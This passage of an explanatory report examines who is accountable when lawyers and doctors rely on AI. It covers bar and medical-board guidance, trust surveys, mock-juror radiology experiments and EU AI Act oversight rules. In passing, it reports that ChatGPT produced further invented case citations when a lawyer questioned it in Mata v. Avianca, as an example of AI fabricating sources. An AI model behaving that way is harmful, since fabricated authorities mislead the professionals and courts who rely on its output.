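The American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, explained how existing duties apply to AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because state authorities license and discipline lawyers. According to the opinion, lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use, protect confidential information and check AI output before relying on it. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for time spent reviewing a draft but not for the time that AI saved.

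The opinion also requires managers to set clear policies on AI and make sure staff follow them. Rule 11 gives them a financial reason to do this, since a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations. In England, the High Court wants heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to ensure that everyone checks research done with AI. In future cases over fake citations, it will ask whether they did. Holding managers responsible too is fairer than punishing only the most junior person involved, and probably more effective, because managers decide how much time and supervision juniors get.

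Some courts have added their own rules. UNC Law Library describes a new state rule that requires anyone submitting a filing to verify that the authorities cited exist and are cited accurately. A federal appeals court in New Orleans considered requiring a special certificate for AI but decided against it. Such a certificate may add little, since lawyers already vouch for their citations by signing the filing. Requiring a link from each citation to the decision in an official database might work better, because the lawyer would have to find the decision and the judge could check it with one click.

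In May 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority also announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The software drafts letters and court documents, and takes each step only with the client's approval. It does not suggest case law, because the regulator considers the risk of invented decisions too high. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same kind of insurance as other firms.

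Garfield's co-founder Philip Young planned to check every document at first and later only a sample. The solicitors will then be accountable for some documents they have not read. Unlike Utah's named prescriber, they have no promise that the regulator won't take action against them. Debt claims suit this arrangement because they are repetitive and the sums are small. A US developer would find the arrangement hard to copy because most states don't allow non-lawyers to own a law firm.

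## Surveys and experiments on trust in professionals

The argument's last premise is that public trust in the professions falls as people rely on AI. Reports on the subject often confuse four things with one another.

People's trust in their own doctor or lawyer comes partly from personal experience and can be noticeably higher than their trust in doctors or lawyers in general. Nikodem, Ćurković and Borovečki (2022), in *Trust in the Healthcare System and Physicians in Croatia*, found that 65.6% of 1,230 people had high or very high trust in physicians, but 78.3% felt that way about their own family physician. People who trust their doctor may still be willing to question advice. Professionals' attitudes to their clients do not show what the public thinks of professionals.

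### A poll from a company that sells AI

In August 2026, the company Use.AI announced an "expertise recession", based on its survey of 15,428 adults. According to TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals*, 53% of respondents use AI to check what experts tell them before deciding whether they agree, and 64% feel more confident challenging professional advice. TechSpot reports that 46% think professional credentials carry less weight than they used to, because people with AI can investigate claims themselves. Younger adults were more comfortable questioning professionals.

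Use.AI's product is an assistant that combines many companies' language models, according to an earlier press release, *How AI is fueling the expert without expertise economy*. The company therefore benefits if people believe AI lets them check experts, though its chief executive warned that AI had spread confidence faster than knowledge.

A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But neither outlet explains how Use.AI found its respondents, and a large sample doesn't correct for having too many AI users in it. If half of all adults used AI, and 70% of those users checked professionals with it, the true share would be 35%. But if three-quarters of the respondents used AI, the poll would show about 53%.

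Use.AI's figure of 53% looks high for the general public. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 randomly selected US adults, in which 51% used AI for research of any kind and 20% sought medical advice from it. The two polls aren't directly comparable, because Use.AI's figure covers every profession and may cover several countries.

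To answer the question about credentials, people also had to remember how much weight credentials used to carry and explain why that changed. Asking about trust every year would detect a change more reliably. The poll is reasonable evidence that many people who use AI check professionals with it, but it does not show that trust in the professions has fallen.

### Checking advice without distrusting the adviser

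Patients can use a chatbot to check a doctor's advice. For example, a patient whose doctor says to lower a beta blocker dose in steps might ask a chatbot why. If the chatbot explains the danger of stopping suddenly, the patient has more reason to follow the advice. Patients also check chatbots against their doctors. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, people compared chatbots' answers with their physicians' explanations, and trusted the chatbots less when the two conflicted.

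Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, surveyed 546 adults in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms and had also seen a clinician in the past six months. People who rated the AI's explanations more highly were more likely to say that AI helped them validate and understand their diagnoses, and those who said so tended to trust physicians slightly more. On five-point scales, each extra point for understanding was associated with 0.20 points more trust.

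The survey found only a correlation, and some people give high ratings to everything. It also left out anyone who had stopped seeing doctors and had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI.

*Directional AI Advice* provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned access to a chatbot. Over a month in 2025, a hospital in Sichuan sent a chatbot link to half of the patients who booked online with certain doctors. In a survey after the visit, 84.5% of those offered the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90% of those not offered it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 4.1 percentage points. But hospital records showed no meaningful difference in how many patients attended, bought their prescribed medicines or completed their tests.

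Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the rate was lower among those offered the chatbot. Of the patients offered the chatbot, 17% used it before their visit. If that share was the same among those who answered the survey, and the offer had no effect on non-users, full compliance would have to fall by about 24 percentage points among users to produce an average fall of 4.1 points. A fall that large is hard to reconcile with the hospital records, but users may have been more likely to answer the survey, in which case the required fall would be smaller.

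The survey measured compliance and satisfaction, not trust. The chatbot warned against antibiotics in 87.6% of the replies that mentioned them, so a patient could hesitate to take one while still believing that the doctor was honest and competent.

### How patients rate doctors who use AI

Reliance on AI could also reduce trust if patients dislike learning that their doctor uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. One version did not mention AI, and the others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

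| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, but the effects were fairly small. If you picked one person who saw no mention of AI and one who did, the first would rate the doctor as more trustworthy about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The three kinds of AI use did not differ significantly from one another. Oddly, even AI for paperwork made a doctor seem less competent. People may simply have disliked an advertisement that boasted about technology, but the experiment did not test one that mentioned another new tool.

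Two newer experiments suggest that patients care about how the doctor uses AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany, most of them in their twenties, imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis.

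The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. When the doctor viewed it alongside the images, AI that suggested a diagnosis scored 0.64 points lower on trust than AI that only highlighted features. The gap shrank to 0.18 points and was no longer statistically significant when the doctor assessed the images independently first.

Many participants said they feared a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor. The trials with planted errors show that this worry is reasonable, and it seems to be widespread in the United States. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, a survey of 524 US adults, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future physicians might rely too heavily on AI. When asked which approach they would trust most for a complex diagnosis, 62.8% chose a physician working alone and 26.7% chose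 a physician who decides first and then consults AI. Only 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a physician checks, although this is how Utah's prescription pilot works.

A doctor who records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion might therefore keep more of the patient's trust. The record would also show a court or licensing board what the doctor had concluded independently.

People may react less strongly to a doctor's use of AI when they already know the doctor. In focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their own provider would not change if the provider used AI, and some saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. People can't always predict their own reactions, but Reis's advertisements and Schaffernak's consultations both featured unfamiliar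 doctors, so their results may not apply to long relationships between doctors and patients.

Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults think it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. Doctors may lose a little trust by disclosing AI use, but they could lose much more if they hide it and the patient finds out.

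### Advisers who feel insulted

Gerri Spassova of Monash Business School and Mauricio Palmeira of the University of South Florida ran four experiments on how advisers react to clients, each with roughly 180 to 300 adults. The experiments often appear in discussions of trust, although they did not measure clients' reactions to advisers. Setionago (2026) explains in *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* that only the first experiment used people with real experience as advisers. In the other three, ordinary adults imagined working in fields such as travel, finance and nutrition.

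In one role-play described in Monash University's *Revealed*, participants imagined working at a travel agency and spending an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. The client then booked through another agent, a person for half of the participants and an AI for the other half. Months later, the client asked for help with a new trip. Participants were less willing to spend time with a client who had booked through the AI.

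The client had taken the earlier booking elsewhere in both versions, so the lost sale can't explain the difference. Travel agents may have lost motivation partly because they reasonably expected someone who had booked through an AI to do so again. That wouldn't explain why advisers also lost motivation when the client used AI only for background information or to complement their advice. Advisers rated clients who consulted AI as less competent and less warm than those who consulted another person.

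The researchers attribute this to advisers feeling offended. Advisers consider AI far inferior to themselves, so a client who treats the two as comparable seems disrespectful. Spassova doubts that better AI will help much, because it would threaten advisers' jobs and sense of worth.

The clients were imagined, and the effect may be weaker when an adviser has known a client for years. If it does occur in practice, clients could get less effort from an adviser they trust as much as before. Monash University quotes Spassova as saying that, for now, clients do better not to tell advisers they consulted AI. That may be sensible when booking a holiday, but it is dangerous in medicine because doctors can't correct AI advice they don't know about.

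The doctors in Sichuan didn't seem to feel the resentment that Spassova and Palmeira found. Of the surveyed patients who had used the chatbot, 80.6% said they told their doctor. After the month, 36.7% of doctors whose patients had been offered the chatbot described communication with patients as very smooth, compared with 30.6% of the other doctors. More of them also said that patients described their symptoms very clearly, although fewer called their patients very compliant. Only 171 doctors answered, so these differences are uncertain.

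### A fall in trust that came before most AI use

Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analysed 24 rounds of an online survey of 443,455 US adults. The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and it fell in every demographic group.

AI chatbots can't have caused most of this fall in trust, because nearly all of it had already happened within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By the spring and summer of 2023, only 42.0% of respondents, before weighting, had a lot of trust. AI use has grown since the survey ended. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 45% of Americans used it for personal purposes in late 2024, and 68% do now.

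The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the survey question changed. Before August 2022, the question was whether people trusted doctors and hospitals to do the right thing about the coronavirus outbreak. Later versions were about doing what is right in general. Perlis and colleagues gave both versions to 4,001 people and found that their answers were strongly correlated (0.76). People who reported more trust on one version usually reported more on the other, but one version could still produce lower trust overall.

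Doctors' reputations were also unusually good in April 2020. In Gallup polls that Perlis's team cites, the share of Americans who rated doctors' ethics highly rose from 65% in 2019 to 77% in 2020, then fell below its 2019 level by 2023. Part of the decline therefore reversed a temporary gain. Most people also kept at least some trust in doctors. In the team's 2023 survey rounds, another 46.8% had some trust and only 2.7% had none.

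The researchers asked people to explain their level of trust in doctors, and used a language model to sort 200 answers from people with little or no trust.

| Reason for low trust | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Financial motives put ahead of patients | 35.0% |
| Poor care or negligence | 27.5% |
| Outside influence or agendas | 13.5% |
| Discrimination or bias | 4.5% |
| Other | 19.5% |

AI was not one of the main reasons, although these answers date from spring 2023, when few people had used it much. Perlis and colleagues also point to politics, since public figures and even some physicians encouraged people to reject expert advice during the pandemic. Misinformation may still be lowering trust. TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) reports that physicians blamed the rise more on social media than on patients' use of chatbots. However, physicians may not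 know where each patient's beliefs came from.

### Whether lower trust is a bad thing

Some of the reasons for low trust are real faults, and people who notice them should trust doctors less. Whether lower trust helps a patient depends on which recommendations they reject. Suppose a doctor makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. A patient who rejects 20 at random will avoid two wrong ones on average, but lose 18 good ones. A patient who uses AI to identify eight of the wrong ones, and mistakenly rejects five good ones, is probably better off than someone who accepts everything.

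Too little trust can do harm. In the 2023 rounds of the US survey, 85.7% of people with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals had been vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 67.6% of everyone else. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and politics, but they could not show that trust was the cause.

In the Sichuan experiment, patients' scepticism of their doctors may have been useful. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to receive a prescription, from a baseline of 87%. For antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, the drop was larger among doctors who had prescribed them most before the experiment. Overprescribing is well documented in China, where hospitals' income depends heavily on how much treatment they provide. If those doctors were prescribing too much, their patients had good reason to question them.

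But the chatbot does not seem to have been very selective. It warned against most drugs and recommended tests freely, which might reduce prescriptions most where doctors prescribed the most, whether or not patients needed the drugs. *Directional AI Advice* attributes this pattern partly to developers' fear of liability, since a harmful drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit but an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. The experiment found no sign of worse health in the short term, but it can't show which of the avoided prescriptions patients needed.

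AI can also lower trust in professionals by exposing mistakes that clients would not otherwise have noticed. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 166 people imagine being patients while they watched a simulated ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Some saw the technician make an error and correct it with help from AI or from reference material. In this study and an earlier one on academic advisers, errors lowered ratings of the human expert even when the final result was right, while trust in the AI hardly changed.

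In the ultrasound study, participants rated the technician's expertise higher when AI monitored the scan automatically than when the technician worked without AI or had to ask it for help. Patients may therefore accept AI more readily as a routine check on a professional than as something the professional turns to when unsure.

### How to isolate the effect of AI

An experiment could give a random half of a large group free access to a chatbot, with regular reminders to use it for a year, and measure both trust and visits to the doctor. It would work best with people who seldom use AI for advice. Before and after the year, everyone would answer the same questions about doctors in general, their own doctor and how often they question advice. A legal insurer could run a similar experiment with members who have a dispute, which would help because nearly all the existing research is about medicine.

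The experiment would have to be large, because many people without free access would start using AI anyway. Suppose 60% of the people given free access and 40% of the others use AI, and using it lowers the share of people with high trust by five percentage points. The groups would then differ by only one point. Detecting that difference reliably from a single survey would take roughly 40,000 people in each group, although comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce the number.

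Even this would miss part of the effect, because both groups would read the same news about lawyers citing invented cases in court filings. Any resulting loss of trust would not show up as a difference between them. Giving whole towns access at different times would capture the influence of friends and local clinics, but not of national news.

The researchers should also show participants fictitious professional advice, some of it wrong, and record which pieces they question. If people with AI questioned more of the wrong advice than before, but no more of the right advice, a fall in their trust in professionals would be a sign of better judgment.

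## How mock jurors assign blame when a radiologist uses AI

Doctors often follow wrong AI suggestions and sometimes reject correct ones. If either mistake harms a patient and the patient sues, a US jury may have to decide whether the doctor was negligent. Real verdicts offer little guidance yet, because most malpractice cases settle privately and the rest take years. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

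### A missed brain bleed, with and without AI

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published a mock-juror experiment in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest, and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

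The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. One did not mention AI. In the others, the radiologist missed an abnormality after using an AI that had either missed it too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. The figures below come from Brown University and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

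| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the share of jurors siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points when the AI had found the brain bleed. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors were not clearly more lenient than in the version without AI, as the small differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 for the brain bleed and 0.77 for lung cancer).

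Some of the extra blame seems fair, because a radiologist who has received a warning knows more than one who has not, and should have to explain why they dismissed it. But a warning is weaker evidence if most warnings are false. If only 10 of every 100 scans that an AI flags contain a bleed, a radiologist will usually be right to dismiss a flag after a careful look. Jurors who don't know how often the AI's flags are wrong may think the radiologist ignored an almost certain diagnosis.

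Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic". When participants knew the AI's error rate, they were indeed more sympathetic to radiologists who had contradicted it. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the researchers gave its false omission rate, the share of scans it calls clear that actually contain an abnormality. A low rate could help the radiologist by suggesting that a bleed the AI missed must have been hard to see. A high rate might hurt the radiologist, since a patient's lawyer could ask why they had relied on such a poor tool.

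### Reading the scan twice

The same team tested a possible defence in a second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026. All 282 participants read the brain-bleed case, and the AI always found the bleed. In the version half of them read, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other version, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it, and missed the bleed both times. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse.

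In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of the paper, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after one reading, but the increase calculated from these figures is 41%.

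The single-reading result is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, which makes that finding more credible. The double-reading result is about the same as when no AI was involved, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Two readings therefore seem to remove the penalty for contradicting a correct AI, although nobody has tested whether they help when the AI is wrong too.

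The experiment can't show why two readings helped. Jurors may have valued the second look, or the fact that the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Testing a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result would separate these explanations. The distinction matters because a hospital could add a second reading that lasts only a few seconds, which would reduce its legal risk without helping patients. In an interview for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledged that reading scans twice takes longer and left it to each practice to weigh the time against the legal risk.

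In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions rather than scans, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Many legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they gave standard care whatever the AI recommended.

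All these participants judged short written descriptions alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Deliberation could widen the gaps. If each of 12 jurors had a 72.9% chance of initially favouring the patient, a majority would do so about 92% of the time, compared with about 39% if each juror had a 50% chance. But a good defence expert could narrow the gaps by explaining how often the AI raises false alarms.

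### When following the AI is safer for the doctor

Suppose a patient has one of two dangerous conditions, and the doctor and the AI disagree about which. If the doctor acts on the wrong diagnosis, the real condition goes untreated. In 100 such disagreements, the AI is right 45 times and the doctor 55 times. The results below assume that every harmed patient sues and that the cases go as the brain-bleed jurors voted.

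| Doctor's choice | AI is right (45 patients) | AI is wrong (55 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI | No harm | 55 harmed, doctor loses about 28 cases |
| Overrules the AI | 45 harmed, doctor loses about 33 cases | No harm |

A doctor who always followed the AI would harm ten more patients but lose about five fewer cases. On these assumptions, and if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, following the AI is safer for the doctor but worse for patients when it is right in 41% to 50% of disagreements. Below 41%, both are better off if the doctor overrules the AI, and above 50%, both are better off if the doctor follows it.

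If an AI flags a bleed that the radiologist can't see, following it usually leads to more tests, which are unlikely to result in a lawsuit even if they prove unnecessary. Overruling it could leave the patient with brain damage if the bleed is real. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State Health News that radiologists therefore have reasons not to disagree with AI, and that patients face anxiety, discomfort and follow-up care as a result. A false alarm can also delay a drug for stroke patients that works only if doctors give it quickly.

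The calculation also assumes that jurors would treat a doctor who gave up a correct diagnosis like one who had agreed with the AI from the start. Jurors might be much harsher if the notes showed that the doctor had found the real problem and then deferred to the AI. A doctor who records an opinion before seeing the AI's would be better protected when overruling it, but would also find it harder to hide an unjustified change of mind. That makes early recording a better safeguard than advising doctors to be independent.

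In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But a radiologist can distrust an alarm and still order another scan to be safe. Radiologists may also be more suggestible than they realise. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, an experiment where radiologists faced no lawsuit, wrong AI alarms raised their rate of false positives from 51.4% to more than 80%.

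### What physicians expect in court

Doctors respond to the legal risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary AI that recommended drug doses. Most said they would completely disregard the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. One saw no harm in rejecting bad options and doing "your own thing". The mock-jury experiments suggest that rejecting the AI is riskier than following it if the AI turns out to be right.

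Several physicians were unsure what to write down. One worried that a lawyer could use a recorded rejection to ask which guidelines the doctor had relied on and how well they knew them. Another thought doctors should document such decisions but, because of the legal implications, had no good plan for doing so. A third felt more comfortable prescribing after consulting a specialist and recording it, even though the responsibility remained "100% on me". An AI's agreement may not offer the same comfort, since it did not clearly protect the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment.

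Leaving a radiologist's disagreement with the AI out of the notes may not hide it. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images. A patient's lawyer could then find the AI's warning but no explanation of why the radiologist rejected it. A short note, such as "flagged area is an old calcification, unchanged since 2023", would give a jury a reason to believe the radiologist had looked at the area.

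All ten physicians worried that doctors would rely on AI without thinking critically, and one said this would be especially tempting at busy times. Nine planned to look at the patient's information first and use the AI as a final check, much like the double reading that jurors favoured. The group was small and recruited partly through the researchers' contacts, so its answers can't show how common these views are, and nobody observed what the physicians did on a busy ward.

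### The moral crumple zone

A careful doctor can still take the blame for a failure that others made likely. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the human nearest the accident may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

The idea grew out of Elish's earlier research on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this even as computers have taken over more of the flying. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, under the certification rules the failure can only be the pilot's.

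Elish's main aviation example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot returned control to two fairly junior pilots. One raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on this model, and to controls that did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

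The pilots made a serious mistake, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. The nearest human also does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused massive overdoses, but the machine had wrongly indicated to its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on the causes and the manufacturer was already at fault. Elish's article is about public perceptions of blame, so it does not show how often courts misplace blame in this way.

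The radiologist in Bernstein's experiment had the scan, the AI's result and the authority to decide, which is too much control to fit the description well. A clinician whose hospital allows only seconds for each result fits it much better. Suppose a hospital schedules two and a half hours for a doctor to approve 300 AI results, or 30 seconds each. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all would take 15 hours. By setting that schedule, the hospital has decided that most results will not be properly checked. If one of those results harms a patient, the blame shifts away from the people who chose the schedule because the doctor signed off on it.

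One reply is that professionals who accept a tool also accept the duty to supervise it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, takes this view. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. This rule is reasonable because the patient can't check the result, while the doctor is trained to check it and can refuse to sign. If overwork fully excused doctors, injured patients would be worse off the more carelessly a hospital used its staff.

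But the argument depends on doctors having a choice, and many employed doctors don't choose their software or workload. *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (Payne, 2024) notes that the FSMB holds doctors responsible even when a hospital or other employer supplies the AI. It would be fairer to hold the doctor responsible for signing without objection and the hospital for making proper checks impossible. A doctor who reported in writing that 30 seconds was too short, and had no real power to change it, should have a much stronger defence.

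### Cross-examining an AI's advice

Courts already have rules for professionals who rely on someone else's expertise. A physician may use a radiologist's reading, for example, but can't follow it blindly. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes applying the same duty to AI advice and calls it a duty to "cross-examine" the advice. Professionals would have to use independent judgment, catch obviously wrong recommendations, and seek clarification when the advice was ambiguous or outside the AI's proven competence. They would not have to repeat all the AI's work.

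Anyone who questions an AI's advice also has to check it against a source that does not depend on the AI. A human consultant who invented a source might admit it or hesitate when challenged, but when the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* questioned ChatGPT, it produced more fabrications. For a scan, the independent source may be the doctor's own reading or a colleague's, since the software may offer no reasons to examine.

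Yao would shift fault towards the developer when its product hides information a professional needs to question the product's answers. The developer should show how uncertain an answer is, where it came from, and whether the case is unlike those in the training data. If software presented invented legal decisions as if retrieved from a database, its developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation. The injured party would have to show that the developer, in the course of business, carelessly supplied false information to guide others, and that someone justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss. If the developer had clearly labelled the decisions as unverified and told lawyers to check them, a lawyer who didn't would bear most of the fault.

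This gives developers a reason to label every answer uncertain, which would not help a doctor choose which ones to check. Courts could ask whether flagged answers are wrong more often than the others. If 20% of flagged answers are wrong and only 1% of the others are, the flag helps a doctor find the errors. If 3% of both are wrong, the flag doesn't help and should not shift any blame.

Fault could shift to the hospital in a similar way. The FSMB says that when a hospital selects an AI tool, it should train doctors to use it, give them reports on its performance, and regularly review how well it works. If a hospital knew its software often missed small bleeds but didn't tell its radiologists, they would lack the information they needed to question it. Yao also wants developers and the organisations that deploy AI to keep tamper-evident records of what it did. If the records were missing, a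 court could draw conclusions against whoever controlled them.

### What medical boards and doctors' groups say

The FSMB's 2024 policy holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. Under the policy, scrutiny increases as a tool's work comes to resemble medical practice. The policy focuses on doctors partly because medical boards can discipline them but can't regulate software.

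The policy is stricter about following AI than mock jurors seem to be. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to explain why, and following one without a reason may breach the standard of care even if the patient recovers. A doctor who does not follow a recommendation should record the reason and be ready to defend it. Even when nobody can trace how the software reached its answer, the doctor must offer a reasonable interpretation of it.

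One sentence in the policy could encourage doctors to defer to AI unnecessarily. It says doctors should generally disagree with an AI only because following it would fall below the standard of care. Often two treatments are both acceptable, and a doctor may prefer the one the AI didn't recommend because it suits the patient better. Doctors should be able to record that as a sufficient reason.

In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) announced a group to draft recommendations on AI, focusing particularly on tools with little or no physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Landi's *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026) reports that by December the federation was pushing for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses conditions or renews prescriptions. Its recommendations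 would take effect only if state boards adopted them.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, wants to divide liability more widely. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that its October framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Pierce (2026), in *AMA Outlines Shared Liability for AI-Related Patient Harm*, adds that physicians should have protection when they have used a tool as intended. The AMA has an obvious interest in protecting physicians, and the protection could be too broad. If the instructions tell doctors to verify every result, they should count as having used the tool "as intended" only if they did so.

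Radiologists disagree about who should take the blame. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

The AMA and the FSMB disagree less than they seem to, because a board could discipline a careless doctor while a court made the developer pay part of the damages. The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can undo a court's division of damages because one party agrees to cover another's legal losses. If a court ordered a developer to pay $600,000 of a $1 million award, such a clause could require the hospital to reimburse all $600,000. The patient would still receive the money, but the developer would have less reason to fix the software.

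## European Union rules on human oversight and liability

The European Union has passed two laws that divide responsibility for harm involving AI. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out what the makers and users of risky systems must do to prevent harm. A new Product Liability Directive defines when a maker must compensate someone its product has injured. This division is similar to the one the American Medical Association wants, in which doctors, developers and health systems share liability.

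The AI Act relies heavily on human oversight, meaning that a person can check, correct or stop an AI system's output. It does not specify how many errors that person must catch.

### What the maker and the hospital must do

Article 14 covers the makers of high-risk systems. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A maker can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

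- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few legal provisions to name a psychological bias. It requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that overseers resist it. In the cockpit experiments, explaining errors in advance reduced only one of the two kinds of error. A maker might claim to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. On a stricter reading, a tool whose users accept nearly all its mistakes breaks the rule however good the manual is, because the article requires oversight to be effective.

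Article 26 covers organisations, such as hospitals, that use a high-risk AI system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. An organisation that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

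The requirement for authority could keep some overseers out of a moral crumple zone. A radiologist whose manager objects to every override does not really have that authority. However, the article doesn't mention time, so a hospital that allows 30 seconds for each scan could still say that its radiologists are trained and free to disagree. The "necessary support" it requires probably includes enough time, but no court has yet had to decide this.

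The Act places no oversight duties on the employed radiologist personally. The radiologist's accountability still depends on national malpractice law and the medical regulator, as it did before AI.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first group includes AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as the law on medical devices. Most software that helps doctors diagnose patients falls into this group. The second group consists of listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, emergency patient triage and helping judges research and apply the law. Lawyers' own research tools are not listed. A program that invents court decisions could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a law firm does.

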